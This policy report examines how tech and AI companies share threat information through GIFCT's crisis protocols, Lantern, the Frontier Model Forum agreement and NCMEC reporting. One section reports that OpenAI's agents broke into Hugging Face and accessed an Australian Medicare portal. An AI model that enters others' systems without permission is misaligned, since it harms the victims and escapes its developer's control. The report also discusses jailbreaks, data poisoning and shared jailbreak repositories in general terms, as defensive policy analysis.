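In September 2025, GIFCT (2025) replaced these levels with three types of activation, which it doesn't rank by severity:

- A **Perpetrator Content Incident** is for attacks in which the attacker or an accomplice produced material, such as a live stream of a murder. Members may add hashes of it to the database.
- A **Digital Footprint Incident** is for attackers who had a significant online presence but produced no media during the attack. Members share information about how the attacker used online platforms.
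- An **Incident Advisory** is for events that are very unclear or have no obvious end. GIFCT keeps members informed and can switch to one of the other types when it knows more.

GIFCT can also provide open-source intelligence, threat briefings and research. After an activation, it sends members a bulletin on the attack and the ideology behind it. The revision followed a review in which participants were widely concerned about AI-generated content around attacks, according to a summary of the GIFCT working group's report.

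GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* says the Operating Board must make a formal decision to start a Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT doesn't mention a Board decision for the other two types of incident. The Board is made up of member companies. In 2025 these were Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, and Discord and Twitch were elected to join them for 2026. Requiring the Board's approval makes a hasty alert less likely, but it means GIFCT has to reach the right people at short notice, possibly at night or on a weekend.

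Once the Board has agreed, GIFCT reviews the material and informs its members and the governments concerned. It may need an intermediary to reach a government. After prisoners linked to Islamic State carried out an attack in Volgograd in August 2024, GIFCT asked the United Nations to pass its information to the Russian government (GIFCT, 2024).

### How often GIFCT has used it

GIFCT activated the framework 35 times from 2019 to 2025, including its improvised response to Christchurch. This table counts the entries in its published lists:

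| Year | Activations | Activations that opened the database to hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 |

The increase in 2025 came almost entirely from activations without hashes, in which companies mainly needed to know what had happened and where the attacker had been active online. Hashes became important again in 2026, with ten Perpetrator Content Incidents in little more than ten months, compared with 13 activations that allowed hashes in the previous seven years. The counts alone don't show whether more attackers are producing footage or GIFCT is using the framework more readily now that it has more members.

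Only about one in eight of the 113 incidents that GIFCT and its members discussed in 2025 led to an activation. These informal exchanges let members prepare before anyone knows whether an attacker has posted a video, and members lose little if there isn't one.

GIFCT's records have some inconsistencies. The later list has five activations for 2024, but the executive summary of that year's annual report gives seven, and the Board chair's letter in the same report mentions formal responses to four events. GIFCT also dates the activation for an attack in Eskişehir, Turkey, to both 12 and 21 August 2024. The lists are good enough to show roughly how often GIFCT raises an alarm, but not good enough to show how quickly it does so.

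### Buffalo, hour by hour

The speed of the response is much better documented for the shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on Saturday 14 May 2022. The gunman, who killed ten people, copied the Christchurch attacker by streaming the attack and publishing a manifesto. All times below are local.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | The shooting begins, and Twitch cuts off the stream within two minutes |
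| 4:52 pm | GIFCT activates the Content Incident Protocol |
| 6:04 pm | GIFCT announces the activation publicly |
| 6:31 pm the next day | GIFCT ends the activation |
| 19 May | Tech Against Terrorism has by now found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms |

The starting time comes from ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) supplies the details about Twitch and the later copies. At most 28 people watched the stream, but millions eventually saw the footage.

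Twitch had already stopped the stream, so the protocol was mainly useful afterwards. GIFCT (2022) reported that members added about 870 distinct items to the database during the activation, roughly 740 images and 130 videos, which other members could then match. GIFCT also alerted the US government, so companies didn't each have to work out whom to call.

People had two hours and 22 minutes to copy the video before the activation. GIFCT was already sharing information with members before it activated the protocol, but its debrief doesn't show how much of the delay came from confirming the facts and how much from reaching a decision. GIFCT had practised activating the same protocol in an exercise four days earlier, so unfamiliarity probably wasn't the main cause of the delay.

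Copies kept spreading because people on large platforms posted links to footage on smaller platforms, which were outside GIFCT and couldn't use its database. Meta told Ofcom that most of what circulated on Facebook and Instagram was links of this kind, though ADL also found the footage itself on both. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would accept hashes of web addresses and PDF manifestos, but acknowledged after the attack that neither was ready. Copies also appeared on TikTok and the video host Streamable, which only joined GIFCT later.

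The evidence that the protocol reduced the spread overall is mixed. Some experts told Ofcom that the protocol and database had contributed significantly to reducing terrorist images and videos on members' platforms since Christchurch. Ofcom also wrote that GIFCT and similar initiatives had notably reduced the spread of footage from live-streamed attacks, especially through their crisis protocols. But in the same report, Ofcom compared Buffalo with a September 2022 attack in Memphis, where a gunman streamed part of a series of shootings. GIFCT activated the protocol in both cases, yet the Memphis footage spread much less. Ofcom concluded that industry responses seemed to have played very little role in how far the footage spread, and thought that a small group of committed followers had made the difference in the Buffalo case.

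The comparison supports Ofcom's point about followers better than its point about industry. GIFCT used the protocol in both cases, so the protocol can't explain the difference between them, but it may have reduced the spread in each. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without an activation, or at least with faster and slower activations. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) suggests recording how long activation takes and how long companies take to act on content, but GIFCT's public list of activations gives only dates.

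### How notice travelled in two AI incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The second incident took longer to come to light. OpenAI learned in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed in June, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, it took OpenAI one to three months to find out and another ten days to almost six weeks to tell the government.

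An alert protocol could have shortened the second of these Medicare delays but not the first, because nobody can send a warning about something they haven't noticed. In the Hugging Face case, a protocol might have helped earlier if it had sent the victim's warning straight to every large developer, with a request to check whether its systems were involved. The time saved depends on when OpenAI started looking and how hard the search was.

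GIFCT's two-hour response to the Buffalo shooting is not a fair standard for either case, because the gunman wanted an audience and the shooting was soon public knowledge. A break-in can stay hidden from both the victim and the developer, and investigators may need days to connect the two.

### What an AI protocol would need

An AI protocol should let members send an alert before they know whose system is responsible. If Hugging Face had needed to name a developer first, it could not have used the protocol on 16 July. Members might send a first alert when they have credible evidence that an AI system has entered someone else's computers without permission, or that an attack on one developer's model could work on others. The shared body could then declare a formal incident if the activity was continuing or several organisations were at risk. GIFCT's informal exchanges and formal activations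 are a useful model for these two stages.

A board of developers should probably not decide whether to announce an incident. GIFCT's Board votes on how to respond to violence by outsiders, but an AI board might have to vote on announcing a member's failure. It would be safer to let an on-call staff member send the first alert and to exclude the affected company from any later vote. That company would still have to contain its system and preserve the evidence. The shared body would contact other developers, victims who aren't members and the relevant government, using an intermediary where it had no contact of its own.

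Warnings to developers and warnings to victims need different deadlines. The shared body might pass on a credible warning within an hour and ask every developer to search its records and reply within 24 hours, even if it found nothing. Negative replies would narrow down the source. A developer could also have 24 hours to warn a victim once it had good reason to think its system was involved, with a fuller explanation to follow. Under that rule, the Australian government would have heard from OpenAI by 1 September at the latest. State laws on reporting incidents to regulators don't replace such a rule, because the victim may be in another country and other developers may need to act immediately.

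The protocol would also need a rule for ending an alert. GIFCT ended the Buffalo activation after considering how long ago the attack had finished and how often people were still trying to upload new versions. An AI body could keep an alert open until the developer has shown that it contained the system and the other members have finished their searches.

As of early December 2026, AI developers appear to have had no public protocol with triggers, roles and deadlines like these. The Frontier Model Forum gave six companies a channel for sharing threat information, and the Paris call in November promised early warnings, but neither included a published emergency procedure. Developers may have private arrangements for calling each other, but these would do little to help a victim such as Hugging Face unless it knew whom to call and the person who answered had authority to start a search.

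## How companies share information that cannot be hashed

Companies that want to warn each other about a person or a way around a model's safeguards must share account details or written descriptions, which raise legal problems that a hash largely avoids. The Tech Coalition already has a channel for such information, GIFCT is preparing to share more than hashes, and members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement in 2025 on sharing it.

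### Lantern

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies share hashes and other signals, such as web addresses, account details, keywords and AI prompts. To join, a company must sign a legal agreement with the other participants and show that it has staff who can investigate signals by hand. Someone must review each signal and attach at least one label before sharing it. The company that receives it must investigate for itself, and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. Account details made up only 6,941 of the nearly one million signals that companies shared in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. They matter most when there is no file to match, and they made up 2,283 of the 2,375 signals about grooming. In one case, signals from Twitch led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be blackmailing boys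 for sexual images. British police later arrested him.

In 2025 companies used Lantern signals to act against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, beyond any action the sharing company had already taken. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* reported far more accounts (102,082) and web addresses (135,077), although companies shared fewer signals that year. The Tech Coalition treats its totals as minimums, because companies choose whether to report results and are still changing how they track them. But it also acknowledges that companies shared fewer account details than before. It wants more recent signals, because the receiver may have already dealt with the abuse that old ones describe. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of the programme's usefulness.

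### Why GIFCT wants more than hashes

In 2025 GIFCT brought together investigators from its member companies in a group called the Investigators Community of Practice. *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that extremists, like people who abuse children, were spreading their activity over several platforms, for instance by coaxing a potential recruit from one service to another. They were also increasingly mixing extremism with other crimes, including child abuse, which makes it harder for a company to decide which safety team should handle a case.

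GIFCT's database can't do much about either problem. An invitation to join a private chat may contain no propaganda to hash, but the name of the account that sent it or the link to the chat could help another company find the same people. The investigators concluded that GIFCT should look for suitable ways to share such signals, with safeguards and advice from human rights specialists.

GIFCT's hash-sharing system passes no user data between companies, so sharing information about accounts needs different legal terms. GIFCT has drafted a new Information Sharing Non-Disclosure Agreement for this purpose. Members already exchange some information about attackers' online activity during emergencies, and the agreement could make such exchanges routine. In its annual report for 2025, however, GIFCT still described the agreement's adoption as "anticipated", and it had not yet reported any results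 from regular sharing of this kind. It planned a Signals Community of Practice for 2026 to work on rules for sharing web addresses and on tracing how users move between services.

### What the FMF's members agreed to share

AI developers began this kind of sharing without first building a hash database. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Only the FMF's six members take part so far, but the FMF plans to try sharing with other frontier developers later.

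Experts and lawyers from the companies had spent about a year working out what the agreement should cover. Meanwhile, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published its threat reports. This carried little legal risk because the companies were publishing the information anyway.

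The agreement covers three types of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could make a model unsafe or insecure or stop it working as intended. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material used for training.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about possible attackers, their methods and technical traces of their activity.
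- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The information must also be specific to frontier AI and relevant to serious risks to national security or public safety. An ordinary fraud that used a chatbot to write letters would probably fall outside these limits. The FMF argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that work on a problem and spares them many reports they can't use. The narrow scope also means members need another channel for many of the abuses they see every day.

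The Frontier Model Forum lets members use the information they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, developing safer models, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and finding weaknesses in their own systems. A company could, for instance, turn a jailbreak shared by a competitor into training examples that teach its own model to refuse similar requests, but it could not use the jailbreak in a sales pitch about the competitor's poor security.

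The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public documents don't explain how the software works, who inside a company can see the material or how long a recipient may keep it. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026, the FMF said it had no part in mandatory incident reporting. That may reassure a company that fears a warning to its competitors will become a report to a regulator. The company must still report the event itself if the law requires it.

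### What the members have exchanged

After almost a year, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that its members had shared information of the agreed types. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories", which are collections of jailbreaks that a developer can run against its own model. Testing a model this way may not protect it against new jailbreaks.

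The FMF also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The guidance covers how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and comes with test datasets. In May 2026 the FMF said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Much of this is hard to verify. The agreement's existence, members and general terms are well documented, though mainly by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The agreement itself isn't among the three public documents on the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. In its statements about results, the FMF doesn't say how many exchanges took place, give an example of a weakness that a member fixed or indicate which companies contributed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government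 Notifications* (2025), a review of what AI companies disclose, it was still unclear in November 2025 how members put the agreement into practice. The FMF has since described the permitted uses and the kinds of material, but not the amounts.

The FMF's claims are plausible, since each company has reason to learn about attacks that might work on its own model, and a list of jailbreaks is easy to copy. But the claims would be true after only a few exchanges, so they don't show that sharing is frequent or that it has made the models much safer.

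### Sharing information about distillation

The best outside evidence that companies use the FMF's channel concerns adversarial distillation, a more commercial problem. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. They call it adversarial when someone does it on a large scale against the provider's terms of service.

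Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. That is an average of fewer than 700 interactions per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach. To detect such an operation, a developer therefore has to notice that many accounts belong together. A warning about what links them could help another developer find the same operation on its own service.

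Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect attempts to copy their models. *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, from the anonymous website The Slop, adds that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. The FMF's *Publications* page lists an issue brief on adversarial distillation from February 2026, so the subject was already on its agenda. Together, these sources make it likely that the sharing happens, but they don't show whether the companies exchange account details or only general descriptions of the method.

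Whether distillation belongs in a safety scheme is debatable. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a House subcommittee that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If its developer then releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. His argument is reasonable, but the FMF's members also lose business when a competitor copies their models. That gives them a stronger motive to share information about distillation than about many other dangers, and makes it harder to tell safety work from commercial self-defence.

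### Public reports and a government centre

Companies can also warn one another by publishing what they find. A July 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute lists seven threat reports that OpenAI had issued since February 2024, on subjects such as phishing, malware, influence campaigns and election interference. Google and Anthropic publish similar reports. Meserole cited one from Google about malware that used AI models to write malicious code as it ran, and one from Anthropic about criminals with limited skills who made and sold ransomware with AI's help.

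Anyone can read these reports, including small developers and likely victims, and the reports cover harms that may fall outside the FMF's agreement. But attackers can read them too, so a company has good reason to leave out working jailbreaks and the details of how it caught someone. The company also decides which cases to publish and when, so another developer may not learn what to look for until months after it first needed to know.

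The US government has considered its own channel. According to The Slop, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing and analysis centre like those in other industries, partly to deal with distillation. In June 2026 Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones. He mentioned the centres in other industries and developers' voluntary arrangements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but no information-sharing centre for AI. This suggests that the centre in the Action Plan was not yet operating, though his organisation also has an interest in keeping its own channel central.

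### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Telling a competitor about an attack doesn't by itself reduce competition, but people who meet to share that information could also agree to delay a product or refuse to serve a customer. Because GIFCT and Lantern leave every decision to the company that receives a signal, it is harder to argue that their members agreed to act together.

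The FMF says its channel complies with antitrust law, but Meserole told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what the law allows. These positions are compatible, since lawyers may be confident about a limited exchange of jailbreaks and much less confident about anything wider. According to The Slop, uncertainty over antitrust had limited cooperation on distillation. Meserole also wanted clear guidance on export controls, which may apply when a warning contains technical details about weapons.

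Distillation is a particularly awkward case because the suspected attackers are AI developers themselves. If three American companies agreed to block the same Chinese company, a court might see competitors colluding to shut out a rival. Each would face less legal risk if it examined its own evidence and decided for itself, even if all three reached the same decision.

### Trade secrets

Information about attacks can reveal a lot about the company that collected it. A jailbreak shows competitors where a model's safeguards fail, and an account of how a developer caught a distillation campaign may show what the developer monitors. A warning about a capability of concern could be even more sensitive, because it might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

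The FMF's limits on use are meant to stop members from exploiting such information, but they are hard to enforce inside a company. An engineer who learns that a competitor's model has become much better at finding software flaws can't forget this when planning the next model. The shared body could remove the sender's name from a warning, but with only six companies taking part, the others might still guess who sent it. It would also have to secure its collection of jailbreaks, because a leak would give attackers a ready-made set of tools.

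### User privacy

Unlike the hash of a propaganda video, which contains nothing about the uploader, a warning about an account has to identify someone so that the receiver can find the account. Lantern therefore allows companies to share a signal only if doing so is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and consistent with terms or privacy policies that users can read.

Lantern has stricter rules for suspects who are themselves children. Under a protocol introduced in 2025, companies must take extra care to check that sharing is justified, and the Tech Coalition helps them send the signal only to the company directly concerned. A shared AI body could likewise send its most sensitive warnings only to the developers concerned. If an attacker appeared to be using two developers' models, the other members would not need to know the attacker's name.

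Conversations are harder to share than account details. The Stored Communications Act's exception for reports to NCMEC doesn't cover a developer showing a competitor what a customer typed. The developer can often describe an attack without personal data by rewriting the prompt with invented details, but not when the warning is about the customer.

Governments may also want access to what companies share. Lantern's participants agree not to accept signals from government officials, to challenge official attempts to access the database, and to disclose any such attempt within 14 days, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights. The FMF, by contrast, is exploring ways to share information with governments. This could help stop someone trying to build a weapon, but it would need clear limits on customer data so that the police couldn't use it to avoid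 the legal process they normally have to follow.

### Liability for what a company has been told

A company that has received a warning can no longer claim that it didn't know. Suppose a developer learns in March that a jailbreak works on its model and does nothing, and in June someone uses the jailbreak to prepare an attack. The victims' lawyers would probably use the warning as evidence against the developer. The developer might have been better off legally if nobody had told it, which gives companies a reason not to join a sharing scheme.

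BSR found a similar risk in Lantern. Companies don't have to act on a signal, but BSR thought that laws might pressure them to act on every one they receive. Some might then hold back from the programme, while others might act automatically to protect themselves. Automatic action would defeat the purpose of requiring each company to investigate.

BSR also stressed that companies need dedicated staff to use Lantern well and should act only after sufficient checks. At the end of 2025, 22 of Lantern's 31 participants worked with signals through an on-screen interface, five had connected their own systems to the database, and four had not yet completed the steps for access. A small company can't read nearly a million signals by hand, so it will have access to many warnings that nobody there has examined. Legislators could protect companies that handle the most serious warnings first and record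 their decisions, without excusing any that ignore an obvious danger.

### Free-riding

Finding a new attack takes skilled people and time, but copying someone else's discovery takes almost no effort. A company may therefore be tempted to collect warnings without contributing any. In 2025, 15 of Lantern's 31 participants shared signals, up from eight the year before.

Some of the remaining 16 companies still contributed by giving feedback or reporting what they had done with a signal. A payment company may be most useful when it acts on signals from others. The Tech Coalition counts all of these as engagement, and 23 companies met its standard. The other eight, including Cloudflare and Zoom, were not yet contributing regularly.

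The FMF hasn't published comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two members contribute most of the information. A developer that monitors its models poorly would have little to share but could still learn a lot from the others. Careful developers still benefit when a competitor fixes a weakness, because a serious attack carried out with any large model could lead to stricter laws for all of them. The FMF could make the exchange fairer by asking every recipient to test a shared jailbreak and report whether it worked. This would take the recipient little effort and give the contributor useful information.

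### What a hash avoids

| Obstacle | Hash of a known file | Warning about a person | Description of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Low risk if each company decides for itself | Companies might appear to be banning a customer together | Details might reveal products or plans |
| Trade secrets | Reveals little about how the company found the file | May reveal how it links accounts | May reveal weaknesses and safeguards |
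| User privacy | No user data needed | Has to identify someone | Can usually leave out personal data |
| Liability | Arises mainly when a file matches | Can arise as soon as the warning arrives | Can arise as soon as the warning arrives |
| Free-riding | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |

A hash protects privacy and trade secrets better than the other signals do, because the receiver learns almost nothing from it unless it already has the same file. For the same reason, a hash can't replace the other signals. A warning about a person is useful only if it helps the receiver find that person, and a description of an attack is useful only if it explains how the attack works, so removing the sensitive details would often make either one useless.

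Companies can still share a description of an attack more easily than a warning about a customer, because nobody loses an account if the description is wrong. This may be partly why the FMF mentions jailbreak repositories among its results but gives no examples of warnings about individual users.

### A banned account, passed from one developer to another

Suppose a man asks developer A's model to write a program that encrypts every file on a network and deletes the backups. He says it is a test for a client. A reviewer closes his account after deciding he is making ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays. Developer A now wants to warn developer B.

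It isn't clear that the FMF's agreement covers this case. Its "threats" include possible attackers, but the FMF defines a threat as an attempt to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and this man simply asked for what he wanted. In this invented example, the two companies therefore use rules similar to Lantern's. Developer A sends the following:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A cryptographic hash of the man's email address | Lets B check whether he is a customer |
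| Category | Ransomware, according to A's definition | Tells B which team should look at it |
| Summary | Asked for a program to encrypt a network and delete backups; said it was for a client | Explains the concern without quoting him |
| Evidence | One reviewer read the conversation; nobody checked whether the client existed | Shows how far B can rely on the warning |
| Action | Account closed on 3 March; the man can still appeal | Warns B that the decision may change |
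| Expiry | 1 June | Tells B when to delete the warning |

Developer A leaves out his name, the text of the conversation and everything else he discussed. The hash of his email address can still identify him, because anyone with a long list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

Developer B hashes its own customers' addresses and finds that he has an account. B may then examine how he has used its model and decide whether he has broken its rules, but it may not close the account just because A did. It also may not pass the warning to anyone else or use the warning for a purpose unrelated to safety. If B finds nothing wrong, it leaves the account open and tells A.

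Now suppose the man was telling the truth. A hospital had hired him to test whether its backups would survive a ransomware attack, and he had a contract to prove it. Developer B's reviewer finds some similar requests, which would normally look like security testing. After reading A's warning, the reviewer concludes that he is a criminal who has moved to another service, and closes his account. He can't finish the hospital's test, and any tools he built on B's model stop working. BSR identified this danger in Lantern, pointing out that signals lose more of their context when they pass between companies and that the harm may be greater if several companies act on them.

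He sends the contract to developer A, which reopens his account. Developer B won't know unless A withdraws the warning. The man doesn't know to ask A to do this, because B told him only that he had broken its rules.

Developer B could have avoided much of this by having its reviewer read the man's conversations before seeing A's summary. If the conversations looked harmless, A's warning would be a good reason to ask him for the contract, but not to close his account. If B still banned him, it could tell him that another company's information had contributed to the decision and explain how to challenge it. B might delay that notice while it preserved evidence or contacted the police, since the notice would also alert a real criminal.

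## How AI companies already use the child-safety and counter-terrorism bodies

Developers A and B are invented, but real AI companies already report to NCMEC, sit on the Tech Coalition's board and belong to GIFCT. They also compare files with hash lists of known CSAM, as social networks do. A match can occur at three points in an AI product and means something different at each.

| Where the match occurs | What a correct match shows | What it leaves open |
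|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data contained a copy of a listed item | Who put it online, and whether the rest of the data is clean |
| User upload | A particular account sent a listed item | What the user wanted the model to do with it |
| Generated image | The output closely resembles a listed item | Whether the model had memorised the item or the user had supplied it |

### Training data and LAION-5B

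Image generators learn from huge collections of pictures, which developers mostly gather from the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that one of the best-known collections, LAION-5B, contained CSAM. The German non-profit LAION had published the collection as a list of more than five billion links to pictures, with captions. Developers had trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

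Thiel had to find illegal pictures without looking at them. He picked out entries that LAION's own software had scored as likely unsafe, then had the linked pictures checked against PhotoDNA hashes. He also searched for entries that resembled the matches, and used a classifier to look for abuse images that weren't on any list. This gave him 3,226 suspected items, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Many of the links had stopped working by then, so the collection had probably once pointed to more.

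LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a new version, having removed 2,236 links that it had identified using lists from the IWF and other child-safety organisations. The new version did not affect models already trained on the old one.

Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon now all say they check their data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before training, according to *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Star. Google and OpenAI had found suspected CSAM and reported it to NCMEC. Anthropic had reported none from its training data, and Meta wouldn't say whether it had found any.

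### Amazon's million false matches

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. It removed all of these before training its models and reported them to NCMEC. Amazon's reviewers later confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.6% were false matches, and Amazon retracted those reports.

Amazon had more than a million false matches because it had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. The rarity of CSAM doesn't explain that number. If Amazon scanned two billion items, a matcher that wrongly flagged one in ten million would have produced only about 200 false matches.

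A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a dataset but not for deciding what to report to a clearinghouse. A developer with billions of pictures loses almost nothing by throwing away a million harmless ones. Amazon could have removed everything its software flagged and reported only what a reviewer had confirmed. It has since adopted that kind of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

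Even the correct reports were of little use at first. NCMEC told the Senate that the police couldn't act on any of them, because they didn't include a location or a suspect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* adds that, by NCMEC's account, an Amazon representative had said the company designed its systems not to collect or keep such information. The reports also left out the file and its hash, an NCMEC employee told Pfefferkorn (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*), so NCMEC could not find the false matches itself.

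In January 2026 an Amazon spokesperson said the company didn't have the data needed for an actionable report. By 22 April it had given NCMEC the web addresses it could find for the confirmed items (Amazon, 2026), so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. An address seldom identifies the abuser, but NCMEC can use it to ask the site to take the picture down, and the police can use it to work out which company to approach for records.

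### Uploads and generated images

A match on an upload should be much more useful to the police, because the AI company can usually connect it to an account. Amazon's Bedrock, a service through which other businesses use AI models, automatically rejects and reports uploads that match known CSAM, much as a photo-storage service does.

Some AI companies nevertheless sent reports with nearly as little information as Amazon's. NCMEC lists four AI services among the companies that often fail to show where an offence took place: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. None of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports contained a usable location. NCMEC at first considered more than 90% of xAI's reports impossible to act on.

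xAI's case suggests that a company can fix this quite quickly. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, told the Senate that after criticism from NCMEC in late 2025 the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January, with fuller details. It also rebuilt its reporting software, which now adds the prompt when a report concerns image generation. The Senate committee credits its own inquiry for the improvements, but that inquiry began in April, so it can't have caused xAI's first round of corrections. NCMEC had already taken the problem to xAI's sister company, X Corp.

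Hash matching is least useful for images a model generates, because a new image has no earlier copy on any list. It can still catch an output if the user has lightly edited a listed image or the model has reproduced one from its training data. Once an analyst has hashed a generated image, later copies of it can be matched too.

Developers who test a model for these failures before release may generate CSAM in the process. Members of the Tech Coalition that build models have written a template for reporting such images to NCMEC. It states that the image came from a controlled test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim, which should keep the police from treating the test as a new case of abuse. A second template, for AI-generated CSAM found in actual use, covers the prompt, the output and any sign that the image has spread to other platforms.

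### What the AI-related totals count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025 it first counted 1.5 million, about 1.1 million of them from Amazon's training-data scans. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now gives a total of more than 400,000, presumably because Amazon retracted its false matches. It breaks the new total down as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
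|---|---|
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
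| AI involved, but its role unclear | More than 200,000 |

Training data thus accounted for roughly three-quarters of the first total but only about 3% of the revised one. The 12,000 reports seem to have come mainly from companies other than Amazon, since NCMEC had listed them separately from Amazon's 1.1 million. But an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that the other companies had made only "a handful of reports", which is hard to reconcile with that number. The "unclear" group has grown from 133,000 in the figures NCMEC gave the Senate to more than 200,000, and NCMEC doesn't explain why on its page.

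The earlier figures misled people for months. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times, which had a slightly higher total, presented the increase as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of the reports from the first half of 2025 came from Amazon, which says none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

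Pfefferkorn blames the reporting form as well as Amazon. The form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which a company might tick for an AI-generated picture, a prompt asking for one, or an old photograph found in training data. NCMEC had known about this ambiguity since at least early 2025. It told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of redesigning its systems to allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still decide how much detail to include.

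She concluded from the Amazon disclosure that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very rare. NCMEC's later breakdown supports her on images that users had generated or possessed, which accounted for just over 7,000 reports. But it also includes at least 175,000 reports of people bringing CSAM to an AI tool or trying to make more from an existing file.

Companies also left the box unticked for much of the AI-generated material they reported. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. Any shared AI body that lets members label their own reports should expect some labels to be wrong and others to be missing.

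The IWF's figures, including the 4,586 AI-generated images it found in 2025, don't depend on companies' labels. HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* cites an IWF figure of a 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* cites an IWF figure of more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, up 14%. Both figures are second-hand, and the second looks more like a full-year total of images and videos. If so, about 3,400 of the items were videos, and the 26,385% rise implies that the IWF found only about 13 videos in 2024. The rise would still be real, but the percentage would be so large mostly because the 2024 count was so small.

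NCMEC's page has no total yet for 2026, but two companies have published their own. xAI sent more than 127,000 reports by 22 April, compared with 135,000 in all of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for January to June, compared with about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or file, and some of xAI's reports may be corrected versions of old ones, so neither total is a count of offenders.

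### What membership gives an AI company

The AI companies in the Tech Coalition include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Stability AI and Nvidia. The reporting templates are probably the clearest example of how AI developers benefit from membership. Without them, each developer would have had to work out alone how to describe a prompt or a failed safety test to an organisation whose form was designed for photographs and videos.

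Five of GIFCT's members provide AI services, but GIFCT doesn't name them. Its categories overlap, so some of the five may be large companies that also run a social network or a search engine. Anthropic, whose main product is the chatbot Claude, is a member but isn't on GIFCT's list of companies that had connected or were connecting to the hash database at the end of 2025.

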